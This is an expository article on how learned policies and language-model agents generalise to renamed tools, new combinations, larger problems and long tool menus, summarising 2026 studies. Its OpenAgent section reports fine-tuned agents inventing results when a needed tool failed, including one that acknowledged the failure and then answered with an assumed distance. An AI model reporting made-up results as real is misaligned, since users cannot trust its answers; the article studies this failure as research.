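where eᵢ is the random vector of action i. The only way to do well in training is to work out from the history what each vector stands for.

Headless-AD trained on slot-machine problems with 4 to 20 arms, each paying out with a different hidden probability. It did as well as or better than the comparison algorithms on problems with up to 50 arms. In a gridworld where each action was a sequence of three moves, it trained on 50 of the 125 possible sequences. Its success rate held up on the 75 unseen sequences and on all 125 together, and it beat versions of Algorithm Distillation retrained for those larger sets on both.

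The random vectors don't indicate what an action does, so the policy can learn an action's effect only by trying it. Trying actions is reasonable with 50 arms and 300 attempts, but not with thousands of tools or with actions that could hurt someone. The vectors must also be perpendicular to one another so that the network can raise the probability of one action without raising others. An n-dimensional space can contain at most n mutually perpendicular vectors, which limits how many actions the network can handle.

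### Shuffled actuators, unexplained symbols and unseen tools

Three sets of experiments from 2026 changed the options after training, or withheld their meanings. Hoppe and colleagues trained their distance-guided policies, which search near a numerical proposal, and two baselines in a small maze, then retested them on altered versions of it. The agent makes four choices per step, each from the same five actuators. One actuator does nothing and the others push in evenly spaced directions. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, each step subtracts 0.05, and an agent that never reaches the goal scores −4.95.

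In the maze whose actuators were numbered in compass order, the distance-guided policy scored 9.58 before the change, 8.28 with two extra actuators and −4.48 with four. With two, it coped but was much less efficient, needing about 34 steps instead of 8 if it reached the goal every time. A policy trained with DNC, one of the baselines, failed with two extra actuators. When the original numbering was already random, no method coped with any extra actuators.

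All three methods failed when the researchers shuffled the actuators, but one of them, which rounds its proposal, had not solved the unchanged maze either. Shuffling the four choices within an action made no difference, because the four pushes add up to the same movement in any order.

A policy that can read may not need its options to be numbered consistently. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that takes both images and text, steer a robot arm by choosing one small movement at a time. The arm had to put a block or a banana on a plate. They changed only how the interface presented the six directions of movement, and ran 20 trials of each version. Arbitrary symbols with a written explanation of their effects worked nearly as well as the normal names with the same explanation. The normal names alone were usable but less efficient.

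When the symbols were arbitrary and unexplained, the model had to try each one, compare the camera images from before and after, and note what it thought the symbol did. It succeeded in 1 of 20 trials and got 23.3 per cent of the meanings right, while matching the six symbols to six directions at random would average 16.7 per cent. Headless-AD had practised this kind of inference on thousands of training problems and received exact observations, whereas Gemini had to judge movements of a few centimetres from pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether such a model could learn unfamiliar symbols from clearer feedback.

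Physical tools come with no number or description, so a robot has to judge them by appearance. *HumanoidToolBench* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a humanoid robot an instruction such as "Pick the tool and move the ball to the target", and the robot must choose a suitable object from a table. Some scenes include a decoy that lacks the property the task requires, such as a 30-centimetre stick when the task needs a 50-centimetre one. GR00T N1.7, one of the two best policies, picked up the suitable tool in 73 to 88 per cent of simulated trials without decoys, depending on the task, and in 59 to 75 per cent with them.

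Jang and colleagues also trained a separate version of GR00T on scenes without decoys, where the suitable tool was the only tool on the table. This version selected suitable tools less accurately when it had not seen those particular tools before. In training, it could succeed by recognising familiar tools without learning what made them suitable. It also carried on with the task when given an unrelated instruction. The researchers ran these two tests on only one policy.

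### The OpenAgent experiments

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on language-model agents, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call the problem OpenAgent. Their agents answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, which look up coordinates, phone numbers, districts and ticket prices or calculate distances. Random strings replace the places' real names, so a model cannot answer from memory. The lookups form a one-way loop from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number back to name. Finding the coordinates for a phone number therefore takes two calls, the first to get the name and the second to get the coordinates.

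The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples. One learned to reproduce correct sequences of tool calls through supervised fine-tuning. The other used reinforcement learning, making several attempts at each question and becoming more likely to repeat the better ones. Its reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for correct format. The researchers tested both versions on 880 questions about different places.

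| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools as in training | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym as the new name | 24–30 | 75–82 | 88–92 |
| Meaningless new name, such as `Tool_a2fb` | 22–23 | 60–68 | 79–91 |
| Familiar name whose description forbids the old use | 19–23 | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| Ticket tool with a new discount | 28–30 | 69–76 | 92–93 |
| Everything moved to a medical setting | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
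| Reversed lookup order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers at the end of training. A range covers separate tests that each changed a different tool.

Small changes to a tool's name could greatly reduce the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered it by 15 points, although inserting "for" into another tool's name had almost no effect. When the model calls a name that no longer exists, it at least receives an error message.

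The forbidden-name test is harder because calling the old name still returns a result. According to its new description, for example, `search_map_coordinates` returns the fixed coordinates of the Eiffel Tower and is only for testing connections, while another tool with an unfamiliar name does the original job. In one failed run with the distance tool, the model called the old name, received a test value of 300.0 and gave that as its answer.

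The replacement tools have the same names as in the synonym test, so comparing the two tests isolates the effect of leaving the familiar name in the list. With that name present, the fine-tuned model lost 18 to 38 points and the reinforcement-trained model lost 18 to 23. On the coordinates tool, the reinforcement-trained model lost 18 points even though it almost never called the forbidden name (0.14 per cent of calls). Something other than a tendency to call the old name must have caused that loss.

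Agents can also ignore useful new tools. The researchers added tools that each did the work of two existing ones in a single call. Each new tool accounted for 6 to 28 per cent of the original model's calls and 4 to 15 per cent of the reinforcement-trained model's, but only about 1 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. Accuracy hardly changed, so counting only correct answers would not have revealed this difference.

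### Why the two kinds of training failed differently

Supervised fine-tuning used demonstrations in which every tool call worked. A model can reproduce such sequences by linking each type of question to a fixed series of tool names, without using the tools' descriptions or results. Lv and colleagues tested this by making a tool reply that it was unavailable and name another to use instead. The reinforcement-trained model answered 89 to 90 per cent of questions correctly, close to its normal accuracy, while the fine-tuned model managed 49 to 65 per cent. The reinforcement-trained model had made its own mistakes in training and received less reward when it ignored an error message, so its training had encouraged it to use the replies.

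Lv and colleagues argue that the model trained with reinforcement learning learned to read tool descriptions because of the same pressure. This part of their explanation is weaker, because names and descriptions always agreed during its training too, so a model that relied only on names would have received the same reward. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate thirty times lower, which may have preserved more of the original model's ability to read descriptions. But that cannot be the whole explanation either, because the original model lost about a quarter of its accuracy when a tool name became meaningless.

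When the only suitable tool failed permanently, making the task impossible, the fine-tuned model typically invented a result as though the call had worked. The reinforcement-trained model's output often acknowledged the failure but still gave an invented answer. In one run, it reported that the distance tool was unavailable, then used an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. Every training question had an answer, so training never rewarded the model for declining to give one.

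Neither kind of training prepared the models for a reversed order. In that test the loop ran from name to phone number, phone number to coordinates, and coordinates back to name, so finding coordinates from a name took two calls instead of one. The tool descriptions stated the new requirements, but both models often acted as if the old ones still applied, and each lost just over half its accuracy. The reinforcement-trained model also made 1.8 calls per question instead of its usual 2.7.

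Reinforcement learning did not protect the model from the reversal because the order never varied during exploration. An agent that read each tool's requirements would have earned the same reward as one that memorised the usual sequence. The reversal also involved new tool names, but synonyms alone had lowered the reinforcement-trained model's score by at most 4 points, so most of its 48-point drop must have another cause. After 400 of 800 fine-tuning steps, the fine-tuned model answered only 13.4 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, fewer than the original model did before any training on the tools.

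### Training on altered examples

As a remedy, Lv and colleagues propose replacing 30 per cent of the fine-tuning data with three kinds of altered examples. Some contain an unexpected reply, such as a redirection to another tool, and show the agent correcting its plan. Others contain a fatal error and show the agent refusing to answer. The rest have reworded tool names and descriptions.

For a model fine-tuned for 800 steps, the altered examples reduced the loss of accuracy from 50.4 to 4.1 per cent on the forbidden-name test, from 45.3 to 5.3 per cent on redirection, and from 28.0 to 9.8 per cent on reversed order. Refusals of impossible tasks rose from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent. Raising the share of altered examples to 40 per cent made all four results slightly worse.

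Each kind of alteration had a fairly specific effect. Training on examples of refusal alone raised refusals to 99.2 per cent but left large losses on the other three tests. Training on unexpected replies alone nearly solved redirection but left refusals at 1.7 per cent. Redirection and fatal errors appear in both the altered examples and the tests, so success on those two may not extend to unanticipated disturbances. Results on the forbidden-name and reversed-order tests are better evidence of a general improvement, since the training examples include neither change. Rewording alone cut the losses on these tests to 14.9 and 10.6 per cent respectively.

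The gain on reversed order is uncertain, however, because the detailed results for the ordinary fine-tuned model show a loss of 52 per cent on that test, not 28. For redirection, they show losses of 21 to 41 per cent, depending on the tool, instead of 45.3. There is clearly an improvement, but its size depends on which figures are right.

The refusal rate does not penalise unnecessary refusals. Lv and colleagues define it as the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent refuses, so an agent that refused every request would score 100 per cent. They report no refusal rate for solvable tasks. The accuracy results show that the retrained model did not refuse everything, but some of its remaining errors could be refusals of questions it should have answered.

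All of these results come from one fairly small model and one set of 12 simple tools. Lv and colleagues repeated many of the tests with a real driving-distance service in place of the simulated distance tool and found the same patterns, so the results are not just a product of the simulation. But we can't tell from these experiments how often larger models make the same mistakes. Gemini's success with arbitrary symbols suggests that a stronger model can follow an explanation without familiar names, although that test included no misleading name and no reversed order. The comparison between training methods also has limited scope, because developers often use supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning.

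### Transfer to tools the agent has never used

An agent using a new application has to work out which of the application's tools do familiar jobs. Someone who has searched for products on a shopping site will expect a music service to have a search function too. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCompass*, found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning represented tool calls internally by application rather than by function. Its representation of searching for a product was closer to those of other shopping calls than to that of searching for a song. In a new application, the agent tried unrelated tools before finding a useful one.

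Discouraging these trials can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because it learns what an unfamiliar tool does partly by trying it. In the same study, MatchTIR, a training method that rewards calls for matching a reference solution, led to fewer calls on unseen applications than ordinary reinforcement learning, but also to fewer completed tasks.

ToolCompass tries to direct the trials instead. During training it takes the network's internal representation of each call and converts it to a vector z of length 1. Each function, such as searching, has a typical direction μ, which is a running average of the vectors for that function. The probability that a call belongs to function k is

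p(k | z) = exp(μₖ · z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the closest direction. Training raises the probability of the correct function and pushes the directions of different functions apart, alongside the usual training for completing tasks. Someone has to label the training tools by function, but the method needs no labels for new tools and adds no computation in use.

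Fang and colleagues tested ToolCompass on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications, with 417 tasks that required unseen tools. Adding ToolCompass to reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 61.2 to 70.0 per cent on those tasks, and from 70.8 to 78.2 per cent on tasks with familiar tools. Across two model sizes, three training methods and two benchmarks, scores rose in all 12 combinations for both familiar and unseen tools. The gain was larger for unseen tools in only six of them. ToolCompass therefore made the agents better at using tools in general, but there is little sign that it narrowed the gap between familiar and new tools.

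## Combining familiar parts in new ways

Combinatorial generalisation, which many papers call compositional generalisation, is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Researchers test for it by splitting the data so that

C_test ∩ C_train = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train,

where C is the set of combinations, P the set of parts and R the set of rules for joining them. In words, no tested combination occurs in training, but every part and every rule in the test does. If a policy fails such a test, unfamiliar parts cannot be the reason.

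### Commands in SCAN

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, is the classic test of this kind. A model has to translate simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. The neural networks of the time did well when tested on a random sample of commands, but often failed when tested on particular combinations that had been left out of training.

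Small language models still do poorly on parts of SCAN. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the training commands. The models got 69 and 78 per cent of new combinations involving "turn left" exactly right, but only 12 and 18 per cent of commands that need longer action sequences than those in training. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence about them.

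Fu and Liu then continued training with reinforcement learning, using eight attempts at each command. With a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0 for anything else, scores on the long commands rose to 18 per cent for Llama and 23 per cent for Qwen, while the turn-left scores rose by only 1 to 2.5 points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern, raised Llama's score on long commands to 23 per cent but did not help Qwen further. Llama's answers then contained 98 per cent of the required kinds of action and matched the right pattern at 92 per cent of positions, but one error in a sequence of 24 or more actions makes the whole answer wrong.

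Most of the improvement came from ranking answers better. Before reinforcement learning, Llama's first attempt at a long command was right 11 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten attempts was right for 23.8 per cent of commands. Afterwards, the figures were 23.9 and 24.4 per cent. The fine-tuned model could already produce most of these correct answers but usually ranked wrong ones higher. On two other datasets, its wrong answers contained more fragments common in the training data than those of the reinforcement-trained models, which suggests that it was relying on familiar patterns.

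### Three sources of error in robot instructions

For a robot, a new combination changes the scene as well as the instruction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, examined which combinations a robot has to practise. An instruction l = (l₁, …, lₙ) lists the parts of a task, such as an object to pick up and a container to put it in. The context z is what the robot observes, and a is its action. Training data follow a distribution p and test data a distribution q. If the policy's loss always lies between 0 and M, and Δ is its average loss in the test minus its average loss in training, then for any part i

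|Δ| ≤ M × ( ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖₁ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖₁ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖₁ ).

Here l₋ᵢ stands for all the other parts, and E is an average over the training instructions. The distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap.

The first term measures how much the part's frequency differs between training and test. The second measures how much its companions differ, and the third how much the situations and actions differ under the same full instruction. In the proof, each joint distribution is a product of three factors, one for each term, and q is replaced with p in one factor at a time. Each replacement changes the average loss by at most M times the corresponding distance.

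The bound is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it is too loose to predict success. Suppose there are 64 possible tasks and training covers B of them, with every part equally common. The first term is then 0 and the second is 2(1 − B/64), which is 1.875 for 4 tasks and 1.5 for 16. Two average losses between 0 and M cannot differ by more than M, so the bound rules nothing out until training covers more than half the tasks. The second term is also the same for any balanced set of 16 tasks, whichever pairs of parts the set includes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which combinations matter.

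### Picking, placing and pressing

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Wang and colleagues trained policies to imitate demonstrations from a motion planner. They varied the number of training tasks but kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, and the training tasks always included every object, container and button.

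| Training tasks | Success on unseen combinations | Loss on training combinations | Loss on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83% | 0.00648 | 0.03421 |
| 8 | 23.93% | 0.00663 | 0.01548 |
| 16 | 82.29% | 0.00667 | 0.00756 |

The policies imitated their training tasks about equally well in all three cases, so training loss alone would not have revealed the difference. They also succeeded more often on an unseen task when more of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training, especially if they had trained on 12 tasks or fewer.

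That result suggests choosing training tasks that together cover every pair. A grid with a row for each object and a column for each container gives such a set if each square holds a button colour and every colour appears once in each row and column. Each of the 16 squares is a task, and together they contain every pair exactly once. No smaller set could do this, because there are 48 pairs and each task contains three. A policy trained on this set succeeded on 78.2 per cent of unseen combinations, while one trained on all 64 tasks succeeded on 78.6 per cent overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16-task set worked better than training on the full set, because each task had four times as many demonstrations.

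The 82.29 per cent in the table is a separate result for 16 training tasks, so these figures do not show that this exact design is necessary. The design's advantage was clearer with very little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned policies already trained on four or six tasks, using 16 or 32 further demonstrations. Success on unseen combinations was higher when these demonstrations came from the pairwise set than when the same number came from random tasks.

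A smaller trial with human demonstrations is less conclusive. After training on 9 of 27 tasks, the policy succeeded on 11.7 per cent of attempts at the training tasks and 13.0 per cent of attempts at the unseen ones. It did no worse on new combinations, but it performed poorly on both sets of tasks.

### Why the skills were probably there already

In a further test, Wang and colleagues first trained a policy on only four tasks: object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. It did well on those four, but its success rate on the other 60 was 0.4 per cent. They then fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, so the 60 were no longer strictly unseen, and success on them rose to 54.7 per cent.

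One demonstration per task is very little data for learning grasping, placing and pressing, and a policy trained from scratch on an equal budget did much worse. Most of the skill must therefore have come from the first stage of training. The policy lacked the link between each part of the instruction and the right skill. In the four original tasks, any one part of the instruction identified the whole task, so the policy did not need to learn that the second part controls the container and the third controls the button.

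Wrong selection may be only part of the explanation, because the extra demonstrations also showed movements that the first stage lacked, such as carrying object 1 to container 2. But the arm had already learned to grasp object 1 and to release things into container 2, so the missing movement was short.

### When one part depends on another

In the pick-place-press tasks, each stage depends on one part of the instruction, and the policy has to learn to ignore the rest. In the study's second kind of task, ignoring the rest is a mistake. The robot must put one object in a container and then a second object in a different container. The instruction names both objects and the second container but not the first container, so the robot has to choose one other than the container it will need later.

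Wang and colleagues always used 12 training tasks but varied how many of the 12 possible pairings of first object and second container those tasks included. As the number of pairings rose from 4 to 12, the robot succeeded more often on unseen combinations and less often put the first object in the container meant for the second. With only four pairings, it also grasped objects less reliably, probably because the policy had learned a false connection between the two objects.

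The task remained difficult, with success in one set of runs at 62 per cent on training tasks and 16 per cent on unseen ones. A training set has to contain the combinations that determine the right action, which may involve more than two parts. The 16-task design includes every pair but only 16 of the 64 possible triples. If the right action depended on object, container and button together, the policy would have no example of the other 48.

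### Robot models that repeat the familiar task

Large pretrained robot models make the same kind of mistake after narrow fine-tuning. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the fine-tuning tasks, the robot always put a cube on the plate of the same colour. The models then had to put cubes on plates of other colours. Their success rates were 98.8 to 100 per cent on the four demonstrated combinations and 1.1 to 8.4 per cent on the 12 new ones.

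In one real-robot trial, a robot instructed to put the blue cube on the green plate put it on the blue plate instead. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to a vision shortcut. During fine-tuning, an image of the gripper holding a blue cube is enough to predict where the cube will go, so the model can imitate every demonstration without using the rest of the instruction.

CRAFT trains the model on altered instructions. For example, a recorded image may show the robot reaching for a red cube, while the new instruction asks for the blue one. No recording contains the right movement for that image. The model forms one internal representation of the skill it needs now, computed from the image and the instruction, and another of the scene, computed from the image alone. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered example with the scene representation from another recording, in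 which the robot does reach for a blue cube, and trains the skill representation until the combination reproduces the recorded movement. In other examples, only a later part of the instruction changes, so the original movement is still correct.

| Model | New cube-and-plate combinations, standard → CRAFT | With a button to press as well, standard → CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% → 84.2% | 0.7% → 62.6% |
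| π0 | 2.8% → 64.3% | 0.3% → 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% → 72.1% | 1.1% → 31.9% |

Both kinds of altered example were necessary. With only the kind that changes the current skill, π0.5 reached 14.7 per cent success on new cube-and-plate combinations. On a real robot, CRAFT raised its success on new combinations from 9 of 60 trials to 43 of 60, while success on the demonstrated combinations stayed at 19 of 20 trials.

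CRAFT assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that changing a later part of the instruction never changes what the robot should do now. The Berkeley task with two containers breaks the second assumption, so training a policy to ignore the later part of the instruction would teach it the wrong behaviour there.

### Problems larger than those in training

A problem can also be new because it contains more of the same parts. In the travelling salesman problem, a solver must find the shortest route that visits every point once and returns to the start. With 100 points, there are about 4.7 × 10¹⁵⁵ possible routes. A learned solver trained only on 100-point problems may have to plan a route through 10,000 points.

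*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers on problems larger than those used to train the learned ones. It also tests a delivery version, in which each vehicle has a limited capacity and returns to a depot. The table gives the percentage by which each solver's routes exceeded a near-optimal reference. The learned solvers were mostly run in their fastest settings. GenSCO, MaskCO and ResizeCO are learned diffusion solvers, while LKH-3 and HGS are conventional search programs that need no training.

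| Solver | 100 → 500 points | 500 → 1,000 points | 1,000 → 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSCO, single route | 3.88% | 0.25% | 24.97% |
| MaskCO, single route | 3.99% | 0.66% | 5.26% |
| ResizeCO, single route | 0.33% | 0.21% | 2.05% |
| LKH-3, single route | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| MaskCO, deliveries | 5.90% | 3.98% | 7.97% |
| ResizeCO, deliveries | 3.18% | 2.76% | −0.10% |
| HGS (short run), deliveries | 2.96% | 2.44% | 0.85% |

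Doubling the problem size made single routes only slightly worse, but a tenfold increase could make them much worse. ResizeCO, the method of Davidovitch and colleagues, did best among the learned solvers. On the largest delivery problems, its routes were slightly shorter than the reference routes, which HGS produced in a much longer run. LKH-3 still found better single routes through 10,000 points, but it took 5.6 minutes on the test set, compared with 34 seconds for ResizeCO.

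ResizeCO also trains at the larger size, so its scores don't purely measure generalisation. It trains first on solved small problems and then on unsolved large ones, with route length as the reward. On the move from 100 to 500 points, skipping the second stage raises its excess route length from 0.33 to 2.71 per cent, and skipping the first raises it to 2.29 per cent, so both stages contribute. The results also depend on how the points are arranged. Davidovitch and colleagues trained ResizeCO only on randomly scattered points, and on realistic delivery problems with 7,000 to 15,000 points its routes were 8.6 per cent longer than the reference.

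### General planning policies

Planning researchers have a stricter aim, a policy that solves every problem of a given kind, or domain, however large. In the Blocks domain, for example, a policy must stack blocks into a specified arrangement. The number of facts that describe a situation grows with the number of blocks, so *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) stresses the need for networks that accept inputs of any size. A common choice is a graph neural network, which represents objects as points and repeatedly passes information between related ones.

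In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025, first presented in 2023), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained such networks by reinforcement learning on small problems. In six of ten domains, the policies solved all or nearly all of the larger test problems. A policy trained on problems with at most seven blocks solved every test problem with 8 to 17 blocks.

The failures in the other domains had identifiable causes. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities, and the network could not determine whether a vehicle carrying a package was in that package's destination city. That requires relating three objects at once, which this type of network cannot do. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added this information to the description of the situation, the policy solved 91 per cent of problems. They then rewarded it for reaching the goal without going in circles,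 rather than for finding the shortest plan, and it solved all of them. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics is so hard that no compact rule is likely to do it for problems of every size.

A policy for one domain normally cannot run in another, because its network has inputs for that domain's particular facts and actions. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) removes this obstacle by describing each fact and action by its role. Its network receives only structural information, such as which action produces a condition that another action needs, and no names. The researchers trained it on seven domains and tested it on large problems from an eighth, repeating this with each of the eight domains as the test domain. On average it solved 22.6 per cent of the test problems, compared with 3.3 per cent for random choice. The results ranged from 4 per cent in Logistics to 68 per cent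 in Visitall, where an agent must visit the cells of a grid. An earlier method that trains separately for each domain has a published average of 92.5 per cent, on a slightly different set of problems.

Ignoring names means that renaming doesn't affect the policy, but it also discards information. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure apart from the type of vehicle, even though only one of them may help at a given moment. Mangannavar and colleagues suspect that this is why GADAR solved only 2.7 per cent of Logistics problems, even though Logistics was among its training domains. A version that kept the names solved 18.6 per cent, but it solved no problems in domains it had not trained on.

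### Varied data or built-in structure

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that, whatever combinations of objects the data contain, two different models of the world can fit those data perfectly and still disagree about an unseen combination. This limits the view that a large network with enough varied examples will learn by itself how parts combine. The alternative view is that the network's designers must build in some knowledge of the parts and their relations.

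Their example is about cars that brake for pedestrian signals. Under one rule, a car usually brakes if any of its signals shows "walk". Under another, it usually brakes if an odd number do. In scenes where each car has at most one signal, the two rules give identical data. If a car has two signals that both show "walk" and no pedestrian is crossing its path, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Data from cars with two signals would settle this case but leave the same doubt about cars with three. Predicting the cases missing from the data therefore requires some assumption, though designers need not write it down. A network's general bias toward simple rules might be enough.

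Varied data had the larger effect in some of the direct comparisons. The Berkeley policy had no built-in division into stages, yet its success rate rose from almost zero to 82 per cent when its training tasks became more varied. In ResizeCO, replacing the network designed to keep track of nearby points with a plain one raised the excess route length from 0.33 to 0.52 per cent, while removing practice at the larger size raised it to 2.71 per cent. Scale alone is less effective, since the robot models that Yang and colleagues tested had been extensively pretrained, yet a few narrow demonstrations made them ignore part of an instruction.

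Built-in structure helps most when data cover few combinations. In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) used 64 simulated tasks that each combine an object, an obstacle and a goal, with real data for only 14. A network that had a separate input module for each part but learned the connections between parts succeeded about twice as often on unseen tasks as one whose designers had fixed the connections. A related model then generated artificial data for the unseen tasks, and policies trained on these data reached 55 per cent success after four rounds. A model that divided its input arbitrarily did much worse. The later rounds required trial runs on the unseen tasks to decide which artificial data to keep.

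The evidence so far favours specifying the parts for a network and letting it learn from varied examples how they interact. Fixing the interactions by hand can go wrong even when the division into parts is correct. Wang and colleagues built a policy that receives only the part of the instruction relevant to the current stage. It did well on unseen pick-place-press tasks after training on few combinations. But in the two-container task, its input did not show which container the second object would need, so training could not teach it to leave that container free. A policy that receives the whole instruction can learn to do this, but it needs examples of the combinations that matter, and their number multiplies with each additional part that affects the right action.

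## Language-model agents choosing from long tool menus

A long tool menu can make a language-model agent fail even when every tool is familiar and the task needs no new combination of them. The agent reads its options as text, so each extra tool lengthens the input as well as adding a choice. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much harm long menus do, partly because they measure different kinds of failure.

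### From menu to call

A program called the harness runs the agent. At each step it sends the model the user's request, the record of earlier calls and the tool menu. Each menu entry has a name, a description and a schema specifying the arguments the tool accepts. The model replies, often after some reasoning, with either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as `search_events` with the argument "dentist". The harness runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again, usually with the whole menu.

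*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a tool description takes about 200 tokens, so a menu of 100 tools adds about 20,000 tokens to each request. Systems with larger catalogues often use a retriever, which ranks the tools by their similarity to the request and puts only the top few on the menu. Simple retrievers look for shared words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

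A run can then fail in four ways. The retriever may leave the right tool off the menu, or the model may see the tool and not choose it. The model may also call the right tool with wrong arguments, such as an event's date where the tool needs its ID, or the run may reach a limit on tokens or calls before the task is finished. Small failure rates compound over several calls. If the right tool is on the menu 90 per cent of the time, the model chooses it 95 per cent of the time when it is there, and the arguments are right in 95 per cent of those cases, a single call succeeds about 81 per cent of the time. If calls are independent, five in a row all succeed only about 35 per cent of the time.

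*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline. It tested 24 models on 750 tasks involving 121 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 39 per cent on tasks that needed one or two tools and 13 per cent on those that needed five or more.

The menu in these tests always included the needed tools, so retrieval could not fail. Of the requirements that the models missed, they never reached a needed tool in 32 per cent, gave wrong arguments in 18 per cent, and used the right tool on the wrong server in 1.5 per cent. In the remaining half, an expected value never appeared in the results. Strict scoring explains some of these misses. People who reviewed one model's runs would have passed about half of those that the automatic scorer had failed.

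Labels of this kind can also hide the effect of a limit on reply length. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) graded 20,408 runs with a program that checked a list of requirements in order and recorded the first one the agent missed. The program labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors. The model had made no tool call in any of these runs, and in 838 of them the harness had cut off its reply for being too long.

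### Choosing from up to 640 candidate answers

*Overwhelmed by Choice* isolates the second cause of failure by always including the right answer in the list and asking the model only for its number. On 1,000 questions that required choosing the relevant passage, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0 per cent with 5 candidates to 28.7 per cent with 160. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95.3 to 62.2 per cent, while the larger Qwen3-30B fell only from 99.3 to 91.2 per cent. GPT-5.4, a stronger closed model, scored 98.5 per cent on medical diagnosis with 5 candidates, 77.5 per cent with 160 and 49.0 per cent with 640. Step-by-step reasoning and self-critique raised some scores, but accuracy still fell as the list grew.

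To test whether the extra text alone could explain the decline, the researchers kept the candidates fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. Average accuracy on the passage questions changed by between −0.4 and +6.4 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on diagnosis fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points. These losses are much smaller than those from adding candidates. But the filler was easy to ignore, because it repeated one short passage that was labelled as irrelevant in its own text. The prompts with 160 candidates also averaged more than 14,000 tokens on both tasks. In a second control, wordier candidates made the prompts much longer but did not consistently reproduce the decline.

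The models' attention did not explain their choices either. With 80 candidates, both models chose early ones too often, even though Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later candidates.

The study also measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer exceeded that of the strongest wrong answer. Adjusted for answer length, this margin fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B as the list grew from 5 to 160 entries, and from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correct answer's score fell much faster than the wrong answers' scores, which the researchers interpret as a collapse of confidence in the correct answer.

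Ordinary noise could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the correct answer has an underlying score of 3, and the wrong answers have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so each added option lowers the probabilities of the others. Going from 4 wrong answers to 159 lowers the correct answer's log-probability by about 2.4. The best wrong answer's log-probability falls by only about 0.7, because the highest of 159 random scores is usually well above the highest of 4. The same effect causes maximisation bias. The margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one shrinks from about 2.0 to 0.3, although the correct answer's underlying score never changed.

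Models also favour options near the start of a list, which noise of this kind does not explain. When three models chose from 160 possible diagnoses in random order, between 46 and 81 per cent of their answers came from the first fifth of the list, compared with the 20 per cent expected without bias. The preference remained when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so the models were not simply favouring small numbers. The researchers also inserted the correct answer at different points in an otherwise fixed list. The later it appeared, the less often the models chose it over the wrong answer they had preferred without it.

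Two remedies change how the model compares candidates. In the staged version, the model picks a winner from each small group of candidates, and the winners compete in further rounds. In the shuffled version, it chooses from the full list in several random orders and then chooses among the different winners. The paper reports gains of roughly 20 points from both with 160 candidates. In its detailed results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5 per cent on the passage questions with a single pass, 71.0 with staged comparison and 76.5 with shuffled comparison. Staged comparison needed 42 model calls per question and shuffled comparison about 6.

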